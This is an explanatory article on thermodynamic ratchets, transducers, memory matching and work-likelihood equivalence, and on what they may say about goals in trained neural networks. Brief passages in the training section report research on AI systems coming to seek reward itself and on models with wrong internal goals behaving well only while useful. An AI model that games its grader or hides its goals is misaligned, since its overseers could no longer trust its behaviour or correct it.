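# Whether thermodynamic transducer accounts of agency illuminate goals in trained neural networks

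## Information ratchets, transducers and the question about goals

An information ratchet is a theoretical machine that moves along a tape of symbols, rewrites them one at a time, and turns whatever order the tape had into usable energy. Physicists study ratchets as models of very simple agents, such as an organism that lives off regularities in its surroundings. They describe ratchets mathematically as transducers, which are machines with internal states that turn an input sequence into an output sequence, possibly at random. Transducers also appear in research on neural networks, the trained programs behind present-day artificial intelligence. People who study those networks often care less about energy than about goals, meaning which outcomes a network's behaviour tends to bring about and whether anything inside the network represents them. Whether the physics of ratchets can help with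 goals is an open question.

### Maxwell's demon and the tape

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called a demon, who works a frictionless trapdoor between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber warms and the other cools, without any work being done. This seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy (roughly, how much remains unknown about a system's detailed state) does not fall on average. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2015), in *Identifying Functional Thermodynamics in Autonomous Maxwellian Ratchets*, describe how physicists resolved the problem. Leo Szilard recast the demon as someone who measures and controls a single molecule, which drew attention to its use of information. Rolf Landauer, Oliver Penrose and Charles Bennett later worked out how much energy must be dissipated in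 handling that information.

Bennett (1982), in *Thermodynamics of Computation*, describes one cycle of the one-molecule version. The demon slides a partition into a box, trapping the molecule on the left or the right, finds out which, and puts a piston on the empty side. The molecule then pushes the piston outward until it has the whole box again, drawing energy from the heat of the surroundings. A one-molecule gas at temperature T has pressure kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and V the volume, so doubling its volume yields kT ln 2 of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The box is now back in its original state, but the demon's memory still holds "left" or "right". Resetting the memory reduces two possible states to one, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, as much as the piston delivered. Bennett argued that this requirement comes from the erasure and not from the measurement,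 which can in principle use arbitrarily little energy. The rule that erasing a bit takes at least this much work is called Landauer's principle.

A corollary is that blank memory can serve as fuel. Bennett pointed out that a tape of N zeros could do NkT ln 2 of useful work as it randomized itself. The University of Washington's *Back to Bennett's tape* illustrates this with cells that each arrive with a particle on a known side. The particle drives a piston, and the cell leaves with the particle anywhere inside. The limit of kT ln 2 per bit follows from counting entropy. Doing work W by drawing that much heat from surroundings at temperature T lowers their entropy by W/T, so something else must gain at least as much. Here only the cell can gain it, and a two-valued cell can gain at most k ln 2, by going from a known value to equal odds of either.

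The work a machine can extract from a tape depends on which regularities the machine can exploit, so the tape need not be all zeros. A tape with the first N binary digits of pi looks random, yet a suitable reversible computer could convert it into zeros using arbitrarily little energy and then use the zeros as fuel. Seven identical copies of one coin-toss tape can yield as much work as six blank tapes, because a machine can use one copy to reset the other six to zeros.

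For a long time, the demon was described only as a being or device with the right abilities. According to *Sequence complexity and work extraction* (2015), Mandal and Jarzynski (2012) gave the first explicit, solvable model in *Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon*. Their demon is a dial that heat moves at random between positions A, B and C. It can pass from C to A only if the bit beside it flips from 0 to 1 at the same moment, and from A to C only if the bit flips from 1 to 0. On a tape of zeros, each net turn leaves a 1 behind, and because fresh zeros keep arriving, the dial drifts one way and can lift a weight. The work never exceeds kT times the entropy the demon adds to the tape, calculated bit by bit in nats. With a heavy weight and a disordered tape, the machine acts as an eraser, and the falling weight supplies the energy to lower the tape's entropy.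 Mandal and Jarzynski call the machine a dud at settings where the weight falls and the tape also becomes more disordered. They also note that some critics suspect the consensus gives random data an unwarranted thermodynamic significance.

### Transducers, and one step of a ratchet

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, give a compact definition of the transducer. It consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a set of memory states with starting probabilities, and a table:

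T(y, r′ | x, r) is the probability that the output is y and the next memory state is r′, given input x and current memory state r.

For each pair of x and r, the entries add up to 1. Past inputs can affect later outputs only through r. The probability of an output sequence, given an input sequence, is a sum over all paths of memory states, where each path contributes the product of its entries and its starting probability. A transducer with only one possible input reduces to a hidden Markov model, a machine that emits symbols according to a hidden state. Physicists commonly use such a model for the source of the tape, so that the source and the ratchet have the same kind of description.

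The ratchet that Boyd and his co-authors designed in 2015 has two memory states, A and B, and reads a tape of 0s and 1s. If it is in B when a 0 arrives, the ratchet and the tape cell stay in contact for a fixed interval while heat randomly changes their joint state. With probability p, the ratchet moves to A and the 0 becomes a 1, which raises a weight. With probability 1 − p, the ratchet moves to A but the 0 stays a 0, and the weight doesn't move. The ratchet then releases the cell, which takes or releases a small amount of energy, and moves to the next one. If that cell also holds a 0, the ratchet, now in A, always moves to B and leaves the 0 unchanged. Whether a 0 can flip therefore depends entirely on the ratchet's memory state.

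The table does not yet include energy. Energy enters through detailed balance, a physical condition that holds because a heat bath at a single temperature drives every jump. Under this condition, the probabilities of a jump and its reverse determine how much energy the jump draws from the bath. *Leveraging Environmental Correlations* (Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2016) gives this energy as kT times the logarithm of the ratio of the reverse probability to the forward probability. A jump that draws energy to lift something is therefore less likely than its reverse.

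A ratchet with only one memory state turns a 0 into a 1 with probability q and a 1 into a 0 with probability p. Each change from 0 to 1 does kT ln(p/q) of work lifting the weight, so a tape of zeros yields q · kT ln(p/q) per cell on average. A heavier load stores more energy per flip but makes flips rarer. The average yield is highest at p = 1 and q = 1/e, about 0.37, where each flip yields exactly one kT. The average is then 0.37 kT per cell, or 0.53 of the ideal kT ln 2.

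### The entropy-rate bound

Working out how well any ratchet could do on a given tape requires a measure of order that detects patterns spread over many symbols, such as the entropy rate h. This is the average uncertainty per symbol that remains once all the earlier symbols are known. Formally, it is the Shannon entropy of a block of symbols (minus the sum of p log₂ p over all possible blocks, where p is a block's probability) divided by the block's length, in the limit of infinite length. Fair coin tosses have an entropy rate of one bit per symbol. The tape 010101… has a rate of zero, even though it has as many 0s as 1s.

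In their 2015 paper Boyd and colleagues proved that the average work per symbol obeys

⟨W⟩ ≤ kT ln 2 · (h′ − h),

where h is the entropy rate of the incoming tape and h′ that of the outgoing one. The reasoning is again the second law applied to everything at once. The bath loses entropy, the tape gains it, and a ratchet with finitely many states settles into a steady condition in which its own memory can absorb no more. Read in the other direction, the inequality gives the least work needed to make a tape more orderly, and Landauer's principle is the special case in which h is one bit and h′ is zero.

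Mandal and Jarzynski had already sketched a case where the entropy rate matters. The bits arrive in matched pairs, as in 0011110011, and a coin toss determines each pair. Zeros and ones are equally common, so counting single symbols reveals no pattern to exploit. But the entropy rate is half a bit per symbol, so the bound allows up to half of kT ln 2 of work per symbol. For the strictly alternating tape, the bound is a full kT ln 2. Boyd and colleagues report a ratchet with memory that extracts positive work from that tape, whereas a ratchet without memory extracts none. They use the phrase "memory leverages memory" for the general lesson that the best extractor's memory reflects the memory of its source.

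The bound is an upper limit that a ratchet may not reach. The one-state ratchet above turns a blank tape into one with an entropy rate of 0.95 bits, so the bound is 0.95 kT ln 2, but the ratchet extracts only 0.53. Boyd and his co-authors found that memoryless ratchets generally fall short in the same way, and that a ratchet with infinitely many states can exceed the bound because its memory can keep absorbing entropy indefinitely. Reaching the bound exactly requires idealized, carefully controlled protocols, which *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) assumes. Under those protocols, an agent can extract at most log₂ n − h per symbol, in units of kT ln 2, from a tape with an alphabet of n symbols.

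### Training, losses and goals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's output is on some examples. A training procedure calculates which small change in each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

The first and longest stage of training a language model is next-token prediction. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of two bits. The average loss is lower when the probabilities match the statistics of the text more closely, and *Thermodynamic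 Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* (2020) links this kind of fit to work extraction.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, a grader scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This process can also strengthen traits that the score doesn't measure. In a toy experiment from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on an action's quality, but another trait was correlated with quality. Training raised that trait when the correlation was positive and lowered it when the correlation was negative, though the reward function stayed the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that larger systems may come to seek reward itself, because tracking the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward.

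That is already talk of goals, a word people use in at least two senses. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate both with a mouse in a maze. On a behavioural definition, taken from MacDermott and colleagues, the mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for cheese" predicts its turns. On a mechanistic account, the goal is a distinct internal state that one could hope to find by looking inside the mouse. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes such a state in people. It steers behaviour towards what is likely to achieve the goal, and it combines with other representations, so that "run the marathon" and "avoid injury" form a single compound goal.

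Each account has problems. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that if the cheese is removed, random wandering is as good a way of pursuing it as any other. It is also hard to tell from the mouse's turns whether it is after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and that it reflects how well a formal model fits the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) are less sceptical and use both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model navigate grid mazes to a goal square, compared its moves with the best possible ones, and decoded its internal activations, where they found a coarse map of the model's position and the goal's. They argue that behaviour alone can mislead, because a failure may show a lack of ability, and a system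 with the wrong internal goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it.

Both camps can start from a minimal definition of a goal as an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change. They disagree about whether the system must also represent that outcome.

### The question, and two ways of reading the physics

In the physics of ratchets, the objective is set in advance. Fiderer and colleagues call the rate at which an agent extracts work a "thermodynamic objective function", rank agents by it, and ask which ones maximize it. No agent in their theory acquires that objective or could have had a different one. A trained network, by contrast, gets its weights from a loss computed from token probabilities or a grader's scores, and that loss does not include the heat its chips give off. The same weights would have the same loss on a less efficient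 chip, and real chips dissipate far more than the minimum of kT ln 2 per erased bit. So it is not obvious that a theorem about which agents extract work fastest has any bearing on what such a network does, let alone on its goals.

The theorems can be read physically, so that they apply to a system only through the heat and work it actually exchanges. Parts of Fiderer and colleagues' paper support this reading. They first describe agents as "abstract logical operations", then recall Landauer's remark that information is physical, and then derive their limits on work from physical assumptions: the symbols sit in stable configurations of equal energy, everything is in contact with a bath at one temperature, and the controlling apparatus ends each operation in the state in which it began. On this reading, it matters whether a chip meets conditions like these, and what its energy use has to do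 with the network's behaviour.

On an abstract reading, the theorems apply to any system with the same mathematical structure, whatever it is made of. The physicists' own work also gives this reading some support. In the 2016 paper, "ratchet" means the physical device and "transducer" means the state machine that describes how it processes information. The abstract reading keeps only the transducer. Ehrlich and colleagues, including Alexander Boyd, who also worked on the ratchets, use transducers to describe interacting agents and train transformers, the usual architecture for language models, to predict what those agents will do. Their definition does not include temperature. On this reading, the kT ln 2 in the bound on work is a conversion factor, and dividing it out leaves a relation between entropies. Anyone who adopts this reading must then say which quantity in a trained network takes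 the place of work, and whether anything in the shared structure corresponds to a goal.

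## Why the best work extractor must remember what its source remembers

Memory matching is the principle that the best extractor's memory reflects the memory of its source. It comes from *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, in which Boyd and colleagues worked out when a ratchet needs any memory.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. W. Ross Ashby, one of its main expositors, considered a regulator meant to hold some outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose there are twelve possible disturbances and three possible responses, and that under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Then at most three disturbances can end in the same outcome, one for each response, so the regulator can't get the number of outcomes below four. To hold a single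 outcome, it needs twelve responses. On a logarithmic scale, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator. Ashby's short version was that only variety can destroy variety, and he called this the law of requisite variety.

Boyd and colleagues replace the disturbances with the tape and the responses with the ratchet's memory states. Their counterpart to Ashby's short version is "memory leverages memory." The parallel is loose because Ashby's regulator keeps disturbances from affecting the outcome, while a ratchet uses up the order in its tape and leaves the tape more random. The physicists' result therefore needed its own proof.

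### What a ratchet can do without memory

The proof starts from an exact formula for the average work per symbol:

⟨W⟩ = kT · Σ π(x, y) · M(x, y → x′, y′) · ln [M(x′, y′ → x, y) / M(x, y → x′, y′)]

Here π(x, y) is the long-run probability that the ratchet is in state x when symbol y arrives. M is the probability of each joint jump of ratchet and symbol, and the logarithm is the energy, in units of kT, that the jump draws from the heat bath. The sum runs over all possible jumps.

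The tape enters this formula only through π. A memoryless ratchet has a single state x, so its π is just the frequency of each symbol, and it extracts the same work from any two tapes with the same proportion of 0s. No finite ratchet can extract work from fair coin tosses, which are already as random as a tape can be. The tape 010101… has the same proportion of 0s as coin tosses, so a memoryless ratchet can't extract work from it either.

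If successive symbols are independent, like tosses of a biased coin, memory doesn't help a ratchet extract more work. Boyd and colleagues proved this for tapes of 0s and 1s. They average the jump probabilities of any finite ratchet with memory over its memory states, weighting each state by how often the ratchet is in it. This gives a one-state ratchet that changes symbols with the same frequencies. For both ratchets, the work equals a term that depends only on those frequencies, minus a loss that measures how far the statistics of the jumps differ from those of the same jumps run backwards. Averaging can shrink this difference but never increase it, so the one-state ratchet extracts at least as much work. The proof doesn't extend to three or more symbols because the averaged ratchet may then violate detailed balance, which the formula for work requires.

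Extracting work from a correlated tape thus requires memory, and that memory has to stay correlated with the current state of the source. *Correlation-powered Information Engines and the Thermodynamics of Self-Correction* (Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2016) describes a ratchet built for the alternating tape. Without a special synchronizing state, the ratchet is equally likely to run in step with the tape, turning heat into work, or out of step, turning work into heat. It loses more per cycle out of step than it gains in step, so it fails as an engine. The synchronizing state lets it get back in step. If the tape occasionally skips a symbol, the ratchet falls out of step, wastes some energy and recovers. Above a critical rate of skips, it can't produce net work, however easily it resynchronizes.

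### The golden mean process

A source with slightly more structure shows how much extra work memory makes it possible to extract. In the golden mean process, the symbol after a 0 is decided by a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, and the symbol after a 1 is always 0. A typical stretch is 0100101000. (Each added symbol multiplies the number of permitted strings by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.) *Thermodynamics of Modularity* (Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2017) uses this process as its main example. The work yields can be calculated from the ideal limit for a two-symbol tape, which is 1 − h per symbol in units of kT ln 2, where h is the source's entropy rate in bits per symbol.

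A 1 can appear only after a 0, and half of the 0s are followed by a 1. If p is the proportion of 1s, then p = ½(1 − p), so one third of the symbols are 1s and two thirds are 0s.

A memoryless agent can use only these proportions. For its purposes, each symbol might as well come from a coin that lands on 0 two times in three. The entropy of such a coin is

H₁ = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits,

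so the agent's best yield is 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 units per symbol.

Now give the agent two memory states, one for "the last symbol was 0" and one for "the last symbol was 1". In the first state, which it occupies two thirds of the time, its uncertainty about the next symbol is one bit. In the second state, its uncertainty is zero. The average is the entropy rate of the source:

h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 bit.

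The best yield is now 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of a unit per symbol, about four times as much. All of it comes from symbols that follow a 1. The agent can predict that such a symbol is 0, so the cell yields a full unit, just as a blank one would. A symbol that follows a 0 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it yields nothing. One symbol in three follows a 1, which gives the average of 1/3.

The agent overwrites its memory at every step, which can take work, but the figure of 1/3 already includes this. Before a step, the memory and the cell have three equally likely combinations: last symbol 0 and cell 0, last symbol 0 and cell 1, or last symbol 1 and cell 0. Their joint entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. After the step, the memory holds the symbol just read, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the cell holds an independent random bit, for a total of 1.918 bits. Entropy has risen by 0.333 bits, and each bit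 of increase lets the agent extract one unit of work.

Boyd and colleagues express the memoryless agent's disadvantage as waste. Their memoryless ratchet produces at least 0.174k of entropy per symbol on this tape. The figure 0.174 is the gap between the two yields, 0.918 − 0.667, multiplied by ln 2 to convert it to natural units.

### Causal states and the proof that memory must predict

Two memory states suffice for the golden mean process because nothing before the last symbol helps to predict what comes next. *Tools for network dynamics* puts two pasts in the same causal state if they lead to the same probabilities for every possible future. The two memory states of the golden mean process are therefore its causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. Shalizi and Crutchfield showed in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that the causal states give the smallest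 representation of a source that still allows accurate prediction, and that this representation is unique.

In 2016, the claim that the best memory mirrors the source's memory was still partly a hypothesis, which the engine for the alternating tape supported. Boyd and colleagues supplied a proof in *Thermodynamics of Modularity*. It rests on the fact that a ratchet works on one cell at a time and has no control over the rest of the tape. Before each step, the ratchet's memory and the current symbol together carry some information about the symbols still to come. Later steps can turn that information into work, but only if it survives the current step. For a ratchet that leaves behind a tape of independent symbols, the least entropy that a step can produce is

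k ln 2 × (I[future; memory and current symbol] − I[future; new memory]),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. This waste is zero only if the new memory keeps everything that the old memory and the current symbol revealed about the future. At the outset the memory reveals nothing about the tape. After one step, a ratchet without waste must hold all that the first symbol reveals about the rest. After two steps, it must hold all that the first two symbols reveal, and so on. A ratchet therefore avoids waste at every step exactly when its memory predicts the tape as well as the entire past would.

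Such a memory must distinguish any two pasts that belong to different causal states, so its entropy can't be lower than that of the causal states. It can be higher, because a ratchet still predicts perfectly and wastes no energy if a designer splits one of its memory states into several duplicates. Efficiency therefore sets a minimum for what the memory contains but doesn't determine how the memory is organized. Physicists studying systems driven by an outside signal had argued that retaining useless information about the past amounts to wasting energy. Boyd and colleagues point out that this isn't true of extractors, since a memoryless ratchet wastes energy despite retaining no useless information, and a ratchet with superfluous states can be perfectly efficient.

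The same arithmetic gives ideal yields for other simple tapes, in units of kT ln 2 per symbol, once the agent has found its place in the pattern:

| Tape | Causal states | Entropy of the causal states | Best yield without memory | Best yield with predictive memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin tosses | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 010101… | 2 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Matched pairs, such as 0011110011 | 3 | 1.5 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
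| Golden mean process | 2 | 0.918 bits | 0.082 | 0.333 |

The agent needs three states for the matched pairs because it may be between pairs, halfway through a pair of 0s or halfway through a pair of 1s. The amount of memory a tape requires doesn't determine how much work it offers. A blank tape and a tape of coin tosses both require no memory, but the blank tape offers the most work possible and the coin tosses offer none. The matched pairs require more memory than the alternating tape and offer half as much work.

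In quantum versions of the problem, memory sometimes makes no difference. *A Demon that remembers* (Huang, 2026) studies agents that extract work from a sequence of correlated quantum states, one at a time. When the source switches between two states that no measurement can perfectly distinguish, an agent with memory does better than one without it over part of the range of settings, and no better over the rest.

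### Ratchets that miss the bound and ratchets that pass it

The yields in the table assume a protocol that changes the energies of the ratchet and the cell very slowly. At every moment, the energies must fit the current probabilities so well that the probabilities would stay the same if the process paused. *Thermodynamics of Modularity* notes that designing such a protocol requires knowing the probabilities of the input in advance.

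The 2016 ratchets are cruder because their energy levels stay fixed during contact with a cell, and the cell relaxes towards equilibrium without further control. On a tape with two thirds 0s, Boyd and colleagues' formula for the best memoryless ratchet gives about 0.048 kT per symbol, or 0.070 units, compared with an ideal of 0.082. Extra memory doesn't help on tapes of independent bits, where no finite ratchet of this type can extract more than the kT/e that a one-state ratchet gets from a blank tape.

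Boyd and colleagues describe an infinite ratchet that exceeds the bound. It extracts 2kT/e, about 0.74 kT, from each symbol of a tape of all 1s, where the bound is about 0.69 kT. The ratchet starts in a known state, and the range of states it might occupy doubles with every step. In effect, it uses up its own initial order as well as the tape's, which no finite agent can do indefinitely.

They also conjectured that a long chain of memoryless ratchets, each tuned to the output of the one before, would approach the bound. *Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite–State Information Engines* (Merhav, 2026) proves a result of this kind, which qualifies memory matching. Merhav's engines are chains of ratchets with fixed energy levels, and each ratchet handles a segment of m cells at once. With long segments and many ratchets, they attain the full limit without internal memory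 by exploiting the correlations inside each segment.

On the golden mean tape, a segment of m symbols has an entropy of 0.918 + (m − 1) × 2/3 bits, since only its first symbol lacks a visible predecessor. The ideal yield per symbol is therefore 1/3 − 0.252/m, which is 0.082 for single symbols, 0.208 for pairs and 0.308 for segments of ten. An agent needs access to the relevant past while it works on a symbol, but that past can be in the segment it is reading. A ratchet that takes one symbol at a time can get that past only from its memory, so the 2017 proof still holds for it. Merhav leaves open the question of how much work an engine can extract at most with a given segment length and number of memory states.

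Merhav's engines also weaken the requirement to know the source in advance. They use the same energy levels for every tape and still approach the limit as the segments get longer. One version sets the levels by Lempel–Ziv compression, a general method for shortening files that contain any kind of repetition, so it has no built-in model of its source. On short segments it extracts less than the limit, by an amount that corresponds exactly to the extra length a general-purpose code needs compared with a code made for the source.

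### How the requirement depends on the task

An agent that extracts work does best with predictive memory, but that memory can be wrong for other tasks. A generator does the reverse of an extractor, using work to turn a random tape into a patterned one. Suppose the desired pattern is the golden mean process, and the generator remembers the last symbol it wrote, just as the best extractor remembers the last symbol it read. Boyd and colleagues calculate that it must then waste two thirds of a bit per symbol, or 0.462k of entropy. Whenever the generator writes a 0, it erases its record of the previous symbol, which was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. Each such erasure wastes one bit, and two thirds of the symbols are 0s.

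A generator can avoid the waste by choosing each symbol one step early and storing that choice in memory instead of the last symbol written. Physicists call such a memory retrodictive because it holds no more information about the past output than the future output requires. *Transient Dissipation and Structural Costs of Physical Information Transduction* (Boyd, Mandal and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that retrodictive memory minimizes the one-time dissipation from starting a generator.

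An agent that consumes a pattern therefore needs a different memory from one that produces it, and the pattern alone does not determine which memory is best. Ashby's law is similarly conditional, since it gives the variety a regulator needs only after someone has decided which outcomes are acceptable. Memory matching applies to an agent that reads one symbol at a time, cannot influence later symbols, and extracts as much work as the second law allows. Such an agent must remember everything in its past input that bears on its future input. The proof assumes that the agent's task is to extract work and shows what the agent must then know about its source. The task cannot be inferred from the memory, because any other task that depends on predicting the same source equally well would require the same causal states.

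## Why the most work and the highest likelihood pick out the same model

An agent with all the memory it needs can still predict badly if it assigns the wrong probabilities to what comes next. In *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu worked out how much work such an agent loses. They imagine a population of agents, each built around a different probability model of the tape. Every agent gets a copy of the same stretch of symbols, and the experimenter keeps the one that extracts the most work. They proved that this is the agent whose model gave the observed symbols the highest probability. Statisticians call that probability the model's likelihood, and maximizing it is a standard way to fit a model to data. Next-token training also maximizes likelihood, because a lower loss means a higher likelihood, so this is the result in the physics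 of ratchets that comes closest to the training of language models.

### The work from one symbol

Suppose a cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the agent's model gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and 1 a probability of 0.2. At first both symbols have the same energy. The agent then changes the energies in three stages.

The agent first abruptly raises the energy of each symbol by −kT ln p, where p is the model's probability for that symbol. This takes 0.22 kT of work if the cell holds a 0 and 1.61 kT if it holds a 1. With these energies, random heat alone would produce 0s and 1s in the ratio 80 to 20. Next, while heat keeps flipping the cell, the agent slowly brings both energies to kT ln 2, so that the two symbols become equally likely. This stage takes no work on average, because the energy of the more common symbol rises a little while that of the rarer symbol falls a lot. Finally, the agent drops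 both energies to their original level and gains kT ln 2 of work, whichever symbol the cell now holds.

The total is kT (ln p + ln 2), so a 0 yields 0.47 kT and a 1 loses 0.92 kT. If the source emits independent symbols and 80% of them are 0s, the agent averages 0.19 kT per symbol, the most such a source allows. On fair coin tosses, the same agent loses 0.22 kT per symbol. It wastes this work at the start of the slow stage, when the cell drifts from even odds to the 80:20 ratio without lifting anything.

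For an alphabet of N symbols, ln N replaces ln 2. On a patterned tape, p is the probability that the model gives to a symbol in the light of all the symbols before it. The agent can set the right energies only if its memory keeps track of the model's causal states. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so L symbols yield

W = kT [ln P(data | θ) + L ln N],

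where θ stands for the model. The term L ln N is the same for every model, so the agent with the most work is the agent with the highest likelihood. On the golden mean tape, the correct model's average logarithm is −(2/3) ln 2, and adding ln 2 leaves (1/3) ln 2, the same third of a unit as before.

### What the formula takes for granted

This result assumes ideal agents, meaning that each one wastes nothing when the tape comes from its own model, that the symbols have equal energies before and after, and that the outgoing tape is completely random. Ratchets with fixed energy levels don't meet these conditions, so the one with the best model need not extract the most work.

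The memory must also start in a known state. By the end of the tape it may be in any of several states, and this spread lets the agent extract some extra work once, much as a blank cell would. Before anyone can use the agent again, its memory has to be reset to the starting state, which takes exactly as much work as the agent gained. The formula is exact only if the total includes the work of resetting. Two agents that make the same predictions then extract the same total work, even if one has two memory states and the other has two hundred.

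Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu call their approach to learning "thermodynamic in its objective". An experimenter uses work as the score for choosing among finished agents, and no process inside an agent adjusts it to raise the score. They contrast this with other research that they call thermodynamic in its mechanism, in which an outside force drives a material, the material's structure changes in response, and physicists ask whether the changes amount to learning. They speculate that driven matter may tend towards higher work production, in which case the universe itself might naturally learn. But *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that nothing guarantees maximum work production in physical processes generally.

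A different engine links work to likelihood without a population of agents. *Optimal Work Extraction and the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Touzo, Marsili and colleagues, 2020) considers a box of gas that a demon divides with movable walls. Suppose there are six particles and three equal compartments, and the demon counts four particles in the first compartment and one in each of the others. The demon lets the crowded compartment expand until the pressures are equal. The compartments then take up 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of the box, which are also the maximum-likelihood estimates of the probabilities of finding a particle in each compartment. The work extracted, here 1.39 kT, is kT times the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed arrangement is under the new compartment sizes than under the old ones.

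In this engine, pressure alone moves the walls to the best-fitting widths. Equal pressure would count as a goal of the gas under the minimal definition. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood is therefore weak evidence of a goal in any richer sense.

Touzo and his co-authors also found a limit that comes from data compression. If the demon may first do work to push the gas out of equilibrium, the average net work per cycle is at most kT times the minimax redundancy, which is the worst-case extra length of a single code that must serve for every possible set of proportions. For six particles and three compartments, the limit is 2.28 kT.

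### Converting a training loss into work

The formula needs only a sequence and the probabilities that a model gave to it, and a language model supplies both. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities, so the equivalent work per token is

kT × (ln N − loss),

with the loss in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives ln N = 10.82. A network with a loss of 2.0 nats per token (2.9 bits) would thus correspond to an engine that extracts 8.82 kT per token, or about 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature. A network that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.82 and extract nothing. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats is worth another 0.1 kT per token, about 4 × 10⁻²² joules.

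These joules are calculated for an imaginary engine, whose tape has cells with 50,000 equal-energy states and whose controller sets the energies from the network's probabilities. They are unrelated to the energy a chip uses per token. The conversion also depends only on the network's outputs. Machines built from causal states can represent any probability distribution over sequences, with infinitely many states if necessary, so every language model has a matching agent in theory. But two networks that give the same probabilities have the same matching agent, even if their internal workings differ.

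The equivalence also requires the models to divide the text into symbols from the same alphabet. Suppose that one model reads a text as 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, another reads it as 4,000 characters from a set of 100, and both give the text the same overall probability. The term L ln N is 10,820 for the tokens and 18,421 for the characters. The character model's engine would extract about 7,600 kT more work because its tape has more room for randomness, even though both models predict the text equally well.

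### Thermodynamic overfitting

A model can fit its training data very well and predict new data badly, which is known as overfitting. The engine's energy levels show why. Take the source that emits 0s 80% of the time, and suppose its first ten symbols are all 0s, which has a probability of about 11%. The model with the highest likelihood gives 0 a probability of 1, and its engine extracts the full kT ln 2 from each of the ten symbols. To match this model, the engine must set the energy of a 1 infinitely high. When a 1 arrives, raising its energy would take infinite work.

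Boyd and his co-authors tested this on a randomly chosen source with two symbols and five causal states. They trained engines with one, two and three memory states on the first L symbols of a sequence, for every L up to 100. For each length, they tried every way of wiring the memory states together and set each state's probabilities to the frequencies observed in that state. This search finds the best engine of each size exactly, so a faulty training procedure can't explain the results.

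Adding memory never reduced the work an engine extracted from its training string. On strings shorter than about 20 symbols, the best engines often extracted the maximum of kT ln 2 per symbol, because their models produced the string with certainty. On new symbols from the same source, the three-state engine had an expected yield of minus infinity for training lengths up to about 50. The losses were infinite because, in some memory states, one of the two symbols had never occurred during training, so the model gave it a probability of zero. With about 100 training symbols, the engine came close to the thermodynamic limit despite having fewer states than the source.

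For less extreme errors, Boyd and colleagues derived the exact waste per symbol. It is kT times the relative entropy between the true probabilities of the next symbol and the engine's probabilities, averaged over the states that the source and the engine occupy. Relative entropy is the average of ln(p/q), where p is the true probability and q is the engine's. In machine learning, it is the gap between a network's loss on new data and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve.

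They propose two remedies, each of which adds a physical penalty during training. One subtracts the work wasted in preparing each of the engine's probabilities, which penalizes probabilities near zero. With their standard setting, the best probabilities then follow Laplace's rule of succession, an old statistical method that adds one to every count. After ten 0s, the rule gives 0 a probability of 11/12. The engine extracts 0.61 kT per symbol in training instead of 0.69, but it gains an average of 0.13 kT on new symbols. The other remedy makes the engine start in a random memory state and find its place in the pattern, which penalizes models whose memory states make needlessly different predictions.

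In a larger test, Boyd and colleagues generated 200 training strings at each of six lengths, from 4 to 128 symbols. Without a remedy, three-state engines could still produce unlimited waste after long training strings. With both remedies, engines trained on 50 symbols did worst in training and best on new data. Physics gives a reason to use these penalties but doesn't determine their strength, which the experimenter chooses. Laplace's rule also follows from Bayesian statistics without any reference to energy.

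Large neural networks differ from these engines in two ways. Their final step normally gives every token a probability above zero, so a single surprising token can't use up an infinite amount of work. A token with a probability of one in a billion would use up about 9.9 kT, a little more than the imaginary engine gains from an average token at a loss of 2.0. Also, some networks already large enough to memorize their training data predict new data better when made even larger, a pattern called double descent. Boyd and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen to an engine with unlimited memory, which can store the training string and treat every other string as impossible. Their warning about excess memory therefore doesn't apply directly to language models.

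### Temperature as a scale factor

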